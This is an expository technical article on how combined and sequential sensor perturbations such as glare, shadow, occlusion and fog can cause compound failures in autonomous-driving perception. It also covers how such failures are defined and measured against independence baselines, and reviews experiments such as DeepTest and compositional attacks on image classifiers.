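# Compound and sequential sensor perturbations in autonomous driving perception

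## How a driving system sees, and what glare, shadow and occlusion do to it

An automated vehicle's perception system turns raw sensor readings into a description of what is on the road, where it is and how it is moving. The vehicle steers and brakes based on that description, so it will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it. Low sun, a hard shadow, fog or a parked van can change what a sensor records while the scene stays the same. Most of what researchers know about these changes, called perturbations, comes from studying them one at a time. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on sensor faults in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* and found little work on combinations.

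Perturbations combine in many ways on real roads. A car may handle glare and a half-hidden pedestrian separately, yet fail when the two coincide or when one closely follows the other. A compound failure is, roughly, a failure under several perturbations that the system can withstand individually. How it could happen here depends on the steps between sensing the pedestrian and applying the brakes.

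### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb from behind a parked van, 50 metres ahead of a car. Sunlight reflects off her coat and passes through the lens of the car's front camera onto a grid of light-sensitive pixels. A processor turns the pixel readings into an image, called a frame, and the camera typically produces ten or more frames every second. If the car also has a laser scanner, the scanner sends out pulses of light and times how long they take to reflect back from her body.

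The detector, usually a neural network, searches the frame and, if it works correctly, puts a box round the woman, labels it "pedestrian" and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. A basic detector processes each frame independently. In the usual design, which the survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) describes as tracking-by-detection, the detector passes its boxes to a separate module, the tracker, which matches new boxes to known objects. The tracker's running record of the woman is called her track.

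The system estimates her speed from the track, because a single box shows only where she is. Prediction modules use an object's past states to estimate its velocity and forecast its path, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains. A planner then chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this modular chain with newer end-to-end systems, which train the stages jointly. In the modular chain, each stage depends on the one before it, and errors tend to build up between stages, as Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. End-to-end training reduces this problem but does not remove glare from the lens.

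### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

Driving systems rely mainly on cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar scans the surroundings with a laser and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Possenti and colleagues' review describes the sensors' strengths and weaknesses as follows.

| Sensor | What it measures | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour of incoming light, in fine detail; distance only by inference | Glare, low sun, darkness, fog, drops or dirt on the lens |
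| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from the return of its own laser light | Fog, rain, snow, dirt on the window, very absorbent surfaces |
| Radar | Distance, speed and direction, from radio echoes | Dirt or water on the cover; echoes that bounce off several surfaces and create ghost objects |

Darkness barely affects lidar, which emits its own light. Fog degrades lidar considerably but hardly affects radar, because radar waves are much longer than fog droplets and pass through them almost undisturbed. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset with graded fog, note that a 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. The droplets strongly scatter lidar's laser light, which has a wavelength close to their size. Radar provides less detail, however, and *ObsDriveBench* (2026),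 a benchmark for driving in bad weather, describes its geometry as coarse. A radar echo may show that something stands 50 metres ahead without showing whether it is a person or a bollard.

### What each perturbation does to the image

Glare occurs when light from a point scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body, reaching pixels other than the one it would illuminate in an ideal camera, as *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024) explains. Near the source, pixels saturate at their maximum value, so a bright coat and a brighter sky both appear the same white, and later processing can only estimate the lost detail. Farther away, stray light causes veiling glare, which brightens dark and bright areas alike and reduces the contrast between them. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*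 (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces this effect to imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. Small, cheap automotive lenses often lack anti-glare coatings and suffer more, according to Alam and colleagues, who list tunnels, low sun, oncoming headlights and snow among the everyday causes of glare. Some light sources also change from frame to frame. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency vehicles, notes that their flashing lights produce flare of varying strength, whereas earlier work had looked at steady street lamps.

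Inside a shadow, differences in brightness become small and detail sinks towards black. Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications*, add that one wide view from a car often holds shadows of several depths, which makes them hard to correct together. The border of a shadow also creates a sharp edge in the image where the road has none. Fences and streetlights, for example, cast long thin shadows that look much like lane lines (*LanEvil*, 2024). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, extended that work to 14 kinds of misleading pattern in 94 simulated scenes. Shadows did the most harm to lane detection, cutting accuracy by up to 7.20%. That figure applies to finding lanes in rendered scenes and does not carry over to detecting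 pedestrians, but an edge that corresponds to nothing solid can mislead other perception tasks too.

Occlusion hides parts of an object. The van in the example hides the woman's legs first. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found that hidden hips, knees and ankles raised the miss rate more than a hidden head or upper body. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on KITTI, a widely used set of labelled German road scenes. The detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones, though the occluded ones also stood farther away on average, which may explain part of the gap. Even when a detector finds an occluded pedestrian, the estimated distance can be wrong. In one frame from the same study, the height of a pedestrian's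 box implied a distance of 20.8 metres, but a depth network gave 13.6 metres because its nearest reading inside the box came from the object in front.

Fog weakens contrast with distance, and here the physics fits in one line. The share of light from an object that reaches the camera, called the transmittance, is

transmittance = exp(−k × depth),

where k measures the density of the fog. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, add artificial fog to KITTI photographs with k = 0.06 per metre at full strength. At half strength k is 0.03, and at 50 metres the transmittance is exp(−1.5), or about 0.22. If the woman's coat and a wall right beside her differ by 80 units of brightness in clear air, they now differ by about 18. The image does not turn dark, though, because droplets scatter ambient light into the lens. *A Data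 Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives the full model: the recorded brightness is the scene's brightness times the transmittance, plus the fog's own glow times whatever remains up to 1. Fog is thus a veil that thickens with depth. At 100 metres this one lets through 5%, the usual definition of the limit of visibility.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so in the same fog a return from 50 metres keeps only exp(−3) of its strength, again about 5%, before any other loss. Droplets near the car also send back echoes, and Panwar and colleagues' simulation replaces the true point with a false, nearer one wherever the droplets' echo is stronger than the true return.

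Rain appears as streaks in the air, leaves drops on the lens and makes the road reflective. Motion blur averages neighbouring pixels, which smears the edges a detector relies on. Mammen and colleagues imitate it by averaging 15 to 34 pixels along a row, a stretch that can be wider than a distant pedestrian. It is hard to establish how much harm each condition does by itself. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained on clear daytime scenes scored 0.46 to 0.58 on pedestrians in fog and snow and 0.31 to 0.42 in rain and at night. These scores don't reliably rank the conditions, because the test photographs, from a collection called ACDC, show fog of unmeasured density, and nobody can tell whether the rain was comparably severe.

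### Severity, confidence and F1

Researchers therefore often add perturbations artificially, at a severity they can set. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 camera degradations at five levels to the same ten video clips. Possenti and colleagues' software has four levels, and Li and colleagues use nine, from 0 to 1. These scales have no common unit, so "the same severity" is meaningful within one study but means very little across studies. Half-strength fog in Li and colleagues' scheme corresponds to about 100 metres of visibility, which a driver could check. Mammen and colleagues' glare is a soft white spot with a radius of 150 to 300 pixels, which would be hard to match to real sun conditions.

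Driving systems count a box as a detection only if its confidence reaches a set threshold. With no threshold, a detector called ALFNet missed 7% of the pedestrians in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test. It missed 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75, because it had boxed many of them with low confidence. The miss rate of another detector, Cascade R-CNN, rose only from 1.2% to 10.8%.

This gives the simplest route by which two tolerable perturbations could add up to a miss. Say the woman's box scores 0.45 in good light, 0.33 in glare and 0.32 in shadow, with the threshold at 0.25. Either perturbation alone leaves her in the output. Together they may well push her under the line, without any special chemistry between glare and shadow. (The numbers are invented; whether real scores fall this way is a matter for experiment.)

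To score a detector over many images, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. Li and colleagues accept a match when the area two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. They then compute

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the false ones and FN the misses. A detector that finds 70 of 100 vehicles and adds 10 false boxes scores 140/180, or 0.78. If fog reduces the 70 to 50 and the false boxes stay at 10, the score drops to 100/160, or 0.625. Their requirement, the level below which a detector counts as failing, is 0.65, so this one would pass in clear air and fail in fog. They chose 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached on the unaltered images. It allows the detectors to be compared, and it is no measure of what is safe.

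### When a bad frame becomes a bad decision

Missing an object in one frame is usually harmless, because the tracker keeps estimating the object's position until it is detected again. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At the assumed ten frames per second, those 14 misses last 1.4 seconds. If they were scattered over a minute, they might have no effect, but the F1 score would be the same because averaging over frames ignores how errors cluster.

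Brief errors can also do harm. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found oscillating braking in 52.4% of runs when detections flickered on and off between frames, even where the individual errors were small. The type of error also matters. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and in about half of them they corrupted the information passing from perception to the driving controls. Missed objects and delays significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in reported position reduced the distance to other vehicles but had no significant effect on collisions. The study covers only one junction, but it shows that a lower perception score does not necessarily mean a more dangerous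 car. Finding out whether perception errors make driving more dangerous requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on what it perceives and so changes what it sees next. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests and found that their misleading road patterns led to wrong driving decisions.

### Together, or one after another

Perturbations overlap when they affect the same sensor reading at the same moment. *LanEvil* gives an everyday example in which a car drives towards a low sun after heavy rain, and light reflecting off the water makes the lane markings invisible. The backlight and the wet road both appear in a single frame, where the problem is easy to see.

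Sequential perturbations occur one after another, close enough together for the first to affect how the system handles the second. Suppose a car comes out of a tunnel into sunlight that whites out several frames. Just as the picture recovers, the woman passes behind the van. No frame contains both the glare and the occlusion, but they are linked by the state of the system, chiefly the camera's exposure setting and whatever remains of her track. An experiment on single images can therefore test the wet-road example but not the sequence in the tunnel example. The existing terminology also favours simultaneous perturbations. Possenti and colleagues, for instance, define "synergistic" faults by causes that act simultaneously.

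These examples are all natural, but people can also produce perturbations on purpose. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) aimed pulsed light at a camera, causing glare and saturation around a pedestrian. Nascimento and colleagues note that different mechanisms can lead to the same output errors. Research on attacks is therefore a fair guide to how a system can fail, but a poor guide to how often it fails in natural conditions, because attackers choose when to act.

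## What counts as a compound failure

Strictly defined, a compound failure occurs when a system fails to meet its requirement under several perturbations together but withstands each one alone at the same severity. With two perturbations, removing either one would let the system meet the requirement. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian half-hidden by a parked van in low sun, the miss is a compound failure only if it took both the sun and the van to cause it.

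Software testers have sorted failures in a similar way for decades. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, proposed counting how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. Old failure reports often lack the detail needed for this count. In a review of medical device recalls that they cite, only 109 of 342 software recalls gave enough detail, and some bug reports for a web browser and a server left it unclear whether a condition was necessary or merely present. The same uncertainty applies to any account of a crash that lists low sun, a wet road and a parked van. An experiment can resolve it by removing the conditions one at a time.

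### Four runs on the same scenes

A test of two perturbations needs a clean run, a run with each perturbation alone, and a joint run with both at the same severities as in the single runs. A failure counts as compound if the system passes the clean run and both single runs but fails the joint run. Three perturbations need eight runs, including one for each pair, because a failure under glare, shadow and occlusion may also occur with only glare and occlusion.

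The clean run is needed because a system that copes with glare will usually, but not always, cope without it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), which explains how epidemiologists study joint causes, distinguishes two patterns. In the weaker pattern, an outcome occurs when both causes are present but not when only one is. The stronger pattern also requires that the outcome not occur when both causes are absent. A camera system can show the weaker pattern without the stronger one. For example, a detector might miss a pedestrian on an unlit road, detect her when either of two lamps is on, and miss her again when both lamps together saturate the pixels. Without the clean run, the detector would seem to fail only when both lamps are on.

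In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) report a complete set of runs, though for robot arms rather than cars. They tested two control models in simulation with clean images, with each of six visual corruptions alone, and with all 15 pairs. One model, OpenVLA, failed 85% of the time under altered lighting alone and 96% under an altered viewpoint alone. When both were present, correcting only the lighting would have lowered the risk of failure by an estimated 0.04, correcting only the viewpoint by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones, so the two corruptions interact strongly. This is still not a compound failure, because each corruption alone caused most attempts to fail.

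### Used-up margin and interaction

A compound failure can occur without any interaction, meaning that neither perturbation makes the other worse. Li and colleagues required an F1 of 0.65, and the highest clean F1 among the three detectors they tested was 0.782, which leaves a margin of 0.132. If, hypothetically, glare and occlusion each lowered that detector's F1 by 0.08, the margin would absorb either loss alone but not both. F1 would be 0.702 with one perturbation, which passes, and 0.622 with both, which fails.

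An interaction is harmful when the joint loss exceeds what the separate losses predict. The table compares the two routes with two similar cases. In every case, the clean F1 is 0.782 and the requirement is 0.65; the other scores are invented.

| Case | Glare alone | Occlusion alone | Both | Both, if losses simply add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-up margin | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.622 | 0.622 | Compound failure, no interaction |
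| Harmful interaction | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.600 | 0.742 | Compound failure with interaction |
| Interaction within the margin | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.680 | 0.742 | Interaction, no failure |
| Glare too strong alone | 0.640 | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.620 | Interaction, but no compound failure |

The difference matters for testing. An engineer can predict a used-up margin by subtracting the two single losses from the clean score, and a better detector or a milder operating limit would fix it. Engineers have to test both perturbations together to find the harmful interaction in the second row, because each perturbation looks almost harmless alone.

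Whether two perturbations interact depends on the baseline used for their combined effect. VanderWeele and Knol show this with old data on lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The expected risk with both exposures would be about 1.5% if the increases in risk added, and about 5.8% if the risks multiplied. The observed risk is therefore much worse than the first baseline predicts but better than the second predicts. They also note that whenever two causes both have an effect, an interaction must appear on at least one of these scales. A claim that two perturbations interact therefore means little unless it states the baseline.

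The same thing happens inside a detector. The invented pedestrian of the previous section had a confidence score of 0.45 in good light, 0.33 in glare and 0.32 in shadow, with the detection threshold at 0.25. If the two losses add, her score falls to 0.20 when glare and shadow occur together, and there is no interaction on the confidence scale. But the detector finds her in the clean run and both single runs and misses her in the joint run, which is as strong an interaction as a yes-or-no result can show. Both descriptions are correct, and an average over many such pedestrians could show an interaction or none.

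### The independence baseline

Adding the losses from two perturbations can give a total above 100%, as when glare removes 60% of correct detections and fog removes 50%. Researchers therefore often use an independence baseline, the joint performance expected if each perturbation removed its own share of correct outputs regardless of the other. According to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, a review of methods for studying mixtures of fungal toxins, Bliss introduced this baseline in 1939 to predict the proportion of animals that two toxins would kill.

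Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, apply the rule to neural networks. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly under one perturbation and 80% under another, independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under both. A third perturbation that leaves 70% correct brings the prediction down to 0.504. They then propose a chi-squared test, a standard way of checking whether observed frequencies differ from expected ones by more than chance. For each combination of perturbations and severities, they compute

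(observed rate − expected rate)² / [expected rate × (1 − expected rate) / N],

where N is the number of images, and add up the results. Under independence, the sum should follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are combinations.

Suppose a single combination has an expected rate of 0.72 and an observed rate of 0.68. With 1,000 images, the test statistic is 0.0016 / 0.0002016, or about 7.9, well above the 3.84 that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty. With 100 images, the same gap gives 0.79, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The approximation behind the test needs more images when the expected rate is near 0 or 1. Arif and colleagues' condition for it to hold requires 24 images at an expected rate of 0.72 and 892 at 0.99.

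The test treats the expected rate as exact, although it is calculated from two measured rates that have their own errors. If the three rates in the illustration came from separate sets of 1,000 images, allowing for those errors would reduce the statistic from 7.9 to about 4.1, only just above the cutoff. If the same images are used for several combinations, the terms of the sum are also not independent. Because the formula squares every gap, a large total indicates that independence fails somewhere, but not whether the pair did worse or better than expected, so a claim about compound failure requires checking the signed gaps.

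A more serious weakness is that the product rule ignores the model's accuracy on unperturbed images. One of the models that Arif and colleagues tested, a YOLOv11 detector on city driving images, was right 82.2% of the time without any perturbation. If two perturbations had no effect, the detector would still score 82.2% under each one and under both together. The product rule would instead predict 0.822 × 0.822, or 67.6%, for the combination, because it counts the detector's ordinary errors twice.

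The cure is to divide by clean accuracy before multiplying. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define a model's robustness to a corruption as its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Ecologists use the same correction. In *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario*, a study of nutrient enrichment and saltwater intrusion, the researchers divide survival under each stressor by survival in the control group, and only then multiply. Written for a detector, the corrected baseline is

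expected joint accuracy = (accuracy under A × accuracy under B) / clean accuracy.

Two harmless perturbations now give the correct result, 82.2%. The correction can also change whether a pair seems more or less harmful than expected. If the model that scored 90% and 80% under the separate perturbations had a clean accuracy of 95% and scored 73% under both, the pair would seem slightly less harmful than expected when compared with the plain product of 72%, but more harmful when compared with the corrected figure of 75.8% (72% divided by 95%). Arif and colleagues' forecasts for larger combinations come from a model trained on test results, including clean accuracy, not from the plain product.

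For the used-up margin in the table, the corrected product is 0.630, compared with 0.622 from addition. A joint score of 0.622 therefore shows no interaction on the additive baseline and a very slight one on the product baseline, and it fails the requirement on both. The product is only a rough guide for F1, because it assumes that each perturbation removes a share of the score, whereas F1 also falls when a perturbation adds false boxes.

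The combined effect of two perturbations can exceed the independence baseline without the perturbations having any special effect on each other. *Analysis of drug combinations*, a methods review from pharmacology, gives an example with two drugs whose effects are identical. A dose of 4 units of either produces 25% of the full effect, so independence predicts about 43% for the two doses together, and anything higher would count as synergy. But 8 units of one drug alone produce 91%, so a combined effect of 60% would count as synergy even though it is far less than the effect of doubling a single drug. Something similar could easily happen with fog and veiling glare, which both reduce contrast. A detector that copes until contrast drops to some level and then fails abruptly would perform worse than the independence baseline predicts under fog plus glare, and equally under fog plus more fog.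 The fog-and-glare failure would still be compound by the strict definition, but its cause would be low contrast, whichever perturbation produced it. An extra run with one perturbation at roughly double strength would help to distinguish this kind of failure from a specific interaction between the two.

### When both perturbations lose the same pedestrians

Even the corrected product assumes that whether one perturbation causes a miss on an image is independent of whether the other does. This is rarely plausible. For example, a distant pedestrian in dark clothes is hard to detect in either fog or shadow.

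If a detector finds 100 pedestrians in clear conditions but misses 20 of them in fog alone and 20 in shadow alone, multiplying the two detection rates (80% × 80%) predicts that it will find 64 when both are present. If it misses the same 20 distant people in each condition, and neither condition makes the other worse, it will still find 80. The product is therefore too pessimistic when the failures fall on the same hard images. If fog and shadow cause it to miss 40 different people, it will find 60. Any of these three results can occur even if every missed pedestrian would also have been missed in fog alone or shadow alone.

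Bliss himself allowed for this. *Drug Combinations*, a review of mathematical models, gives his formula with a term r for how closely susceptibility to one agent goes with susceptibility to the other:

joint effect = E₁ + E₂ × (1 − E₁) × (1 − r),

where E₁ is the share affected by the stronger agent and E₂ the share affected by the weaker. With r = 0 this is the ordinary independence rule. With r = 1 the pair does no more than the stronger agent alone. In the example, r = 0.5 would give a joint loss of 28 pedestrians, between the 20 of full overlap and the 36 of the plain product.

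A pessimistic baseline can hide real compound misses. If fog and shadow each make the detector miss the same 20 of 100 pedestrians, and it finds 64 when both are present, the joint result exactly matches the product of the two individual detection rates. The chi-squared statistic is zero, and a researcher would report independence. Yet the important result for safety is that the detector found 16 pedestrians in fog alone and in shadow alone but missed them when both were present.

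Where the perturbations are artificial, researchers can easily solve this by running all four conditions on the same images and listing the pedestrians missed only in the joint run. Researchers comparing foggy drives with clear ones can't do this, and neither can epidemiologists, because nobody can live the same life with and without asbestos. VanderWeele and Knol describe what researchers can still prove from the overall rates. Suppose a detector misses 15% of pedestrians in glare, 20% under occlusion and 45% under both. Then it misses at least 10% (45 − 15 − 20) only when the two coincide, even if every pedestrian missed in a single run was also missed in the joint run and none was missed in both single runs. If it also misses 5% in clean conditions, at least 5% of all pedestrians are detected in the clean run and both single runs but missed in the joint run. The reasoning holds only if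 the groups are otherwise comparable. When the subtraction leaves nothing, as with 36 − 20 − 20 in the fog example, compound misses may or may not have occurred.

### Order and cancellation

Two perturbations can be combined in more than one way, and their order can change the result. The image attacks in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) brighten an image by adding to each pixel's value, then clip the results to the limits for stored brightness, here 0 and 1. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.8 and the wall behind her 0.9. Adding 0.3 gives 1.1 and 1.2, and clipping turns both into 1.0, so the edge between coat and wall disappears. Clipping first would change nothing, because both values start within the limits. Brightening would then give 1.1 and 1.2, which still differ but can't be stored in an ordinary image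 file.

Because of clipping, the order of the two perturbations changes the result, even at the same severities. Darkening the clipped image by 0.3 leaves the coat and the wall both at 0.7, so the pedestrian's outline is still lost. If the image is darkened first, the values fall from 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.5 and 0.6, and brightening then restores them exactly.

The order of perturbations does not always matter. *TSS* (2020), a method for proving that a classifier's output will not change, relies on the fact that blurring, shifting the image sideways and adjusting brightness and contrast give the same result in any order. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and adding 0.1 to every pixel adds 0.1 to every average, provided that nothing is clipped. But *CARBEN* (2022), an interactive demonstration of combined attacks on image classifiers, shows predictions changing when a user rearranges the same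 perturbations. Testing every order requires many more tests. Arif and colleagues calculate that three perturbations with six levels each, including zero, make 216 combinations if order is ignored and 916 if it is counted.

Physics should determine the order in which natural conditions are applied, but modellers disagree. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a survey on ships' vision systems, darkens the scene first, then adds rain or snow, and adds haze last, so the haze obscures the raindrops. Li and colleagues' road model applies fog before visible rain or snow, so the drops stand out in front of the fog. Real drops fall at every distance, so the nearest should look sharp and the farthest hazy, and each order is right for only some of them. A compound failure found with one order may therefore not occur with the other, and reporting the order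 at least lets others check.

Cancellation also complicates the statistics. VanderWeele and Knol note that a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects proves that some cases needed both causes, but only if neither cause ever protects anyone. Smoking plausibly never prevents lung cancer, but alcohol may prevent strokes in some people and cause them in others. Brightening can likewise help a detector find a pedestrian in a dark underpass and make it miss one against a bright sky. For such perturbations, showing that some failures needed both requires either the stricter subtraction used above for glare and occlusion or a comparison of the same pedestrians across all four runs.

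The order in which software edits one frame differs from the order of events on the road. For sequential perturbations, the single runs must keep the timing of the joint run. One run has glare at the tunnel exit and no van afterwards, and the other has the van at the same moment as in the joint run but no glare before it. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing combinations of settings may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. A list of which conditions were present omits when they occurred, and the time between them may determine the outcome for a tracker.

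### Moving the requirement

Whether the same detector and images show a compound failure depends on the required score. The four scores in the used-up-margin example were 0.782, 0.702, 0.702 and 0.622. With a requirement of 0.65, they show a compound failure. If the requirement is 0.60, the detector passes every run. If it is 0.75, glare alone and occlusion alone each make the detector fail, so the joint failure is no longer compound.

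Two perturbations produce a compound failure only when the requirement is above the joint score and no higher than the lowest of the other three scores. Here, that range is from just above 0.622 to 0.702. If a study publishes all four scores, readers can apply whatever requirement suits their purpose, which they cannot do if it reports only that a system "failed under both". A wide range is also better evidence than a narrow one, since a joint score of 0.648 could miss a requirement of 0.65 because of a few images.

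Li and colleagues checked how much their choice of minimum F1 score mattered, using 63 pairings of a detector with a set of one to three weather conditions. At a minimum of 0.65, 43 pairings included both passing and failing settings, compared with 25 at 0.60. At 0.70 the number was again 43, but one detector failed even in clear weather, where its F1 was 0.699. At that minimum, no combination of fog, rain and darkness can count as a compound failure for that detector.

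## Experiments that put several corruptions into one image

The definition of a compound failure is easiest to apply in image experiments, because software can add the same corruptions to the same photographs in every run. Researchers have combined corruptions since at least 2017, mostly to find errors quickly or to train more robust networks. Few set out to learn whether a failure required the combination, so readers often have to do extra arithmetic to learn anything about combinations from the results.

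### Chained transformations in DeepTest

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool for finding errors in networks that steer a car from camera images. The accidents they list as motivation include one from a 2014 Hyundai competition, where a car's sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians. A news report blamed the car's shifting angle in the rain and the direction of the sun. Tian and colleagues tested three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by the online school Udacity. These networks output only a steering angle, so the errors in these tests are wrong steering angles rather than missed pedestrians.

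DeepTest can make simple changes to a photograph, such as blurring, brightening, rotating or shifting it, and can add fog or rain. Trying every combination would take too long, so Tian and colleagues chose combinations by neuron coverage, the share of a network's computing units that at least one test image activates above a threshold. The search picks two simple changes at random strengths and applies both to a photograph. If the result activates units that no earlier image had activated, the search keeps the image, gives those two changes priority in later attempts, and uses the image as another starting point, so an image can accumulate four or more changes. Otherwise it tries another pair, and after a set number of failed attempts it moves on to another starting image.

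Combining transformations activated more of the networks' units. In the image-processing part of one network, Chauffeur, 100 original photographs activated 46% of the units and 7,000 singly transformed versions activated 75%. The search for combinations reached 88% with only 254 images. Chauffeur also has a memory component that draws on the previous 100 frames, where the choice of transformation made almost no difference to which units responded. Tian and colleagues did not explain why, although memory is where one perturbation could affect how a network handles the next.

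The correct steering angle for a synthetic image is unknown, so Tian and colleagues assumed it should stay close to the human driver's angle for the original image. They counted an error when the squared deviation exceeded five times the network's usual mean squared error. They found 330 errors under single simple changes, 741 under rain, 4,448 under fog and 820 in the images from the search. These counts can't be used to rank the conditions. For single changes, the researchers kept only settings that left the average error near its original level, because a strongly rotated image may require different steering, but they didn't filter the chains this way. One network, Rambo, also produced 666 of the 820 errors from the search and 4,112 of the 4,448 in fog.

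These results do not establish a compound failure, because Tian and colleagues do not report whether each change in a failing chain, applied alone at the same strength, left the steering correct. Images entered the test set because they activated new units. A strong brightness change could have caused an error by itself, even if the chain also included a small, harmless shift. Tian and colleagues also retrained the third network, Epoch, with foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, but they give no result for images with both fog and rain.

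### Searching for the worst combination

Later work searched for errors directly. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. Their attacker knows everything about the network and may change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, and add a pixel attack. A pixel attack is a faint pattern calculated to mislead a particular network, and it changes each pixel by no more than a few of its 255 brightness steps.

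The search chooses how strong each change should be and the order in which to apply them. To choose the strengths, it finds the direction in which a small adjustment would increase the network's error, takes a step that way, and repeats this up to ten times, staying within the allowed range. Six changes can be ordered in 720 ways, so trying every order on every image would be slow. Instead, the search keeps a table of weights for which change comes first, second and so on, raises the weights that increase the error, and then derives an order from the table.

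Hsiung and colleagues found that the order of two changes affected how often they fooled a network trained to resist pixel attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A contrast change followed by a pixel attack fooled the network on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly, while the reverse order fooled it on 48.8%. A plausible reason is that the attacker fits the pixel pattern to the current image, so changing the contrast afterwards makes the pattern less effective.

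The table compares their results for an ImageNet network with no special training (76.1% clean accuracy) to the independence baseline. Each row adds one more change, and the last column gives the baseline corrected for clean accuracy.

| Changes available to the attacker | Newest change alone | All changes so far | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Hue, saturation | 72.5% | 45.8% | 48.5% |
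| The above and rotation | 68.2% | 33.4% | 43.5% |
| The above and brightness | 69.2% | 25.8% | 39.5% |
| The above and contrast | 71.8% | 21.1% | 37.3% |

Accuracy falls below the baseline at every step, and the gap grows from about 3 points to 16. Some of that gap comes from the search for a harmful order. When Hsiung and colleagues applied all five changes in random order, the network classified 31.2% of the images correctly, compared with 20.6% when they searched for the order. The hue attack is also unlike any effect of weather, since it may turn every colour in the picture into any other.

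### What the CARBEN figures can and cannot support

*CARBEN*, the demonstration and ranking built around these attacks, reports similar figures for small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10. Its leading network, which Hsiung and colleagues trained on combined attacks, was right on 85.37% of clean images. It kept 41.92% under the pixel attack, 70.33% under the other five changes together (called semantic attacks, because they leave the meaning of the picture intact) and 21.70% under all six. The corrected baseline for all six is

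0.4192 × 0.7033 / 0.8537 = 0.345, or 34.5%.

The measured accuracy is almost 13 points lower, which looks like a strong harmful interaction, but the comparison is rough. One reason is that the two pixel attacks differ. The 41.92% figure comes from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, whereas the joint test uses a single, weaker attack to save time. Hsiung and colleagues give both figures for a similar network. Using the weaker attack throughout raises that network's baseline from 33.8% to 37.8%, compared with a measured 21.9%, so matching the methods widens the gap.

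The other difficulty, which is harder to fix, is that the attacker chooses new strengths for every test, so the brightness change in the joint run may differ from the one in the semantic run. The independence baseline assumes fixed perturbations, but here only the limits on their strength are fixed. The joint search also has more settings to try on each image, so it will find more errors even if the changes do not interact.

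The pixel attack alone made the network's answer wrong on 43.45% of all test images (85.37 − 41.92), the semantic attacks alone on 15.04%, and all six changes together on 63.67%. The subtraction used earlier for glare and occlusion gives a firmer conclusion, that at least 5.18% of the images (63.67 − 43.45 − 15.04) withstood both separate attacks but failed under the joint one. The pixel attack was stronger when tested alone, so fewer images withstood it and the figure is conservative.

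These are the closest this line of work comes to proven compound failures, although an image "withstood" an attack only in the sense that the search found no error. They also depend on a pixel pattern computed to fool the network, which glare and fog do not produce. Networks with ordinary training cannot be used to test for compound failures this way, because the pixel attack alone reduces their accuracy to zero.

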